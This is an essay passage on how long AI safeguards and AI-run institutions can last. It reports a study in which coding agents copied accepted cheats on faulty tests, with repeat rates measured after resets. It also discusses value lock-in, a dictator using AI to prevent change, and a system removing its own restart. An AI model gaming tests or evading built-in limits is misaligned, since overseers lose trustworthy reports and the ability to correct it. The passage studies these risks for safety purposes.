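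Some evidence supports resets, however. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had not seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated, so the reset removed most of the effect. In the large networks, none of the agents cheated on the second problem.

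The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That suggests training can prevent this kind of cheating, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most cases Vaid planted the first cheat. A real maintenance team might see fewer cheats, but it might also work for years without anyone checking whether its tests were right.

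### Who would own the servers?

The running costs might be manageable. Suppose an AI maintainer needs five hours a week on hardware that rents for $10 an hour. That would cost $2,600 a year, which an investment of about $87,000 would cover indefinitely at a 3 per cent return after inflation. A filter company could set that aside before it closed. Running the same hardware day and night would cost about $88,000 a year and need an investment of nearly $3 million.

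But an AI system can't ordinarily own a bank account or sign a contract with a cloud company, so the filter company would have to leave the money to a trust or a charity. The trustees would be people, who can die, resign or decide to spend the money on something else. The cloud company could also close the account, or switch off the maintainer on a government's orders.

It would also be hard to hold an AI maintainer responsible for its mistakes. If it installed a bad repair that made a hospital's records unreadable, the patients would need somebody to sue. *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (Zorz, 2026), an interview about a tool that people supervise, already raises the question of who is responsible for a bad repair. A judge could pressure Lavabit's owner with fines, but an AI maintainer has no money of its own to lose, so a court would probably turn to the trustees or the cloud company. Either might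 find it easier to shut the maintainer down than to defend it.

Forethought's institution avoids these difficulties only because it is so powerful. Its staff could produce their own energy and materials, and no court could overrule it. That would make it much more durable than a charity that relies on a cloud provider, but also much harder to correct if it was wrong.

### Preserving a mistake

Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. Suppose an AI institution had started filtering what people could read in 1960, by the laws and customs of the time. If its storage had been perfect and its staff's values had never drifted, it would still be removing advice for gay teenagers today. Each reset would restore the views of 1960, and the majority would support those views in every vote.

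A dictator could use the same methods deliberately. Formation Research, a group that studies how such situations might arise, points out that past tyrannies changed when one leader replaced another. Even in North Korea, each new leader brought a different personality and abilities. An AI system could prevent those changes, so a tyrant's death would no longer give people hope of something different.

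Formation Research suggests several ways to make such a system less permanent. Its designers could add small random errors to its parameters, make it restart regularly so that its control lapsed, or build it to stop working after a certain time. Each has a drawback. Random errors would also make the system worse at its useful work, and a system that could change its own design might remove the restart. With a fixed lifetime, as with the expiry date on a chip licence, somebody would have to decide whether to renew it.

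Forethought describes the permanent adoption of bad values as a possible existential catastrophe. It suggests that an institution might be stable except for a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. This is probably the best version of the idea. But a vote needs an electoral roll, honest counting and people who are free to disagree, so human institutions would again have to supervise the AI one. If those institutions failed, the AI staff would have to either keep following their last instructions or decide for themselves what the voters would have wanted.

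The danger of preserving outdated standards depends on how much power the maintainers have. A school annoyed by a filter that still enforced the manners of 1960 could remove it, but nobody could remove an institution that controlled the world's armies.

### How long does a safeguard have to last?

A safeguard may not need to last even one lifetime. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, thinks the work of AI safety has no end date. He argued in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (March 2025) that powerful technologies have usually spread, and that some of the people who get them will be careless or malicious. Nuclear technology shows why technical success isn't enough. It reliably does what its owners want, but the danger of nuclear war remains because it comes from governments. Casper therefore emphasizes expert government agencies, openness from developers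 and preparation for disasters more than alignment.

Casper's earlier post *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* considers what it would take to end the danger for good. Whoever controlled the most powerful AI would have to keep it away from reckless people, want a good future for everyone, and avoid being corrupted or overthrown. They would also have to keep the AI aligned and be able to recover from disasters. No government has come close to managing this indefinitely. Casper's example of a long-lived one is the Republic of Venice, which changed substantially over its roughly 1,100 years.

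One commenter on the 2025 essay wrote that the critical period will last "a few decades at most". The commenter argued that far more capable AI systems or enhanced humans will then be in charge, and that their greater intelligence will solve most of the coordination problems that defeat today's institutions. Casper answered that this seemed to rely on AI becoming so powerful that ordinary institutions lose control to a small group, which Casper thinks is unlikely. Casper also worries that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied relying on a takeover, and expected institutions to change as they did after democracy and the internet arrived, only faster.

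Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also plan around a limited period, but want to use it differently. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a ban on developing the most advanced AI. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, argues that monitoring couldn't enforce the ban forever, because researchers would eventually find cheaper ways to build AI, or somebody would evade it. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the ban shouldn't last forever, since that would probably require draconian control over people's thoughts and activities. They think it only needs to last until biotechnology can produce much more intelligent researchers, who might be able to build superintelligence safely at the first attempt.

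These views would lead to quite different designs.

| View | How long a safeguard must work | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety never ends | Indefinitely, through repeated repair and replacement | Institutions that can correct it and recover when it fails |
| The critical period is a few decades | Until more capable systems take over | Reliability until then, and successors that are properly aligned |
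| A ban needs only to buy time | Until people can build superintelligence safely | Worldwide enforcement, and a way to end it |

Suppose a safeguard has the same chance of failing permanently each year. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, it can fail no more than about once in 285 years on average, and to have the same chance of lasting a million years, no more than about once in 9.5 million years. Any fixed yearly chance of failure above zero is too high for a safeguard that has to last forever. If Casper is right, whether somebody can replace a safeguard after it fails matters more than how rarely it fails.

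If the commenter is right, safeguards might only need to work for thirty years, but a mistake at the end could be permanent. Keeping today's AI under control for three decades would achieve little if people then handed power to systems with the wrong goals. If the prediction is wrong, and more capable systems arrive but don't solve coordination problems, people would still need safeguards, and the institutions that used to repair them might have closed because everyone expected the problem to be over.

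A ban meant only to buy time could have to last decades. If biotechnology produced more intelligent people by altering embryos, for example, the first would need twenty years or more to grow up and become researchers. Even with rules built into chips, somebody would have to keep producing the chips, inspecting data centres and changing the rules as AI became cheaper to build. Once the new researchers were ready, the people running the ban would have to agree to give up their power.
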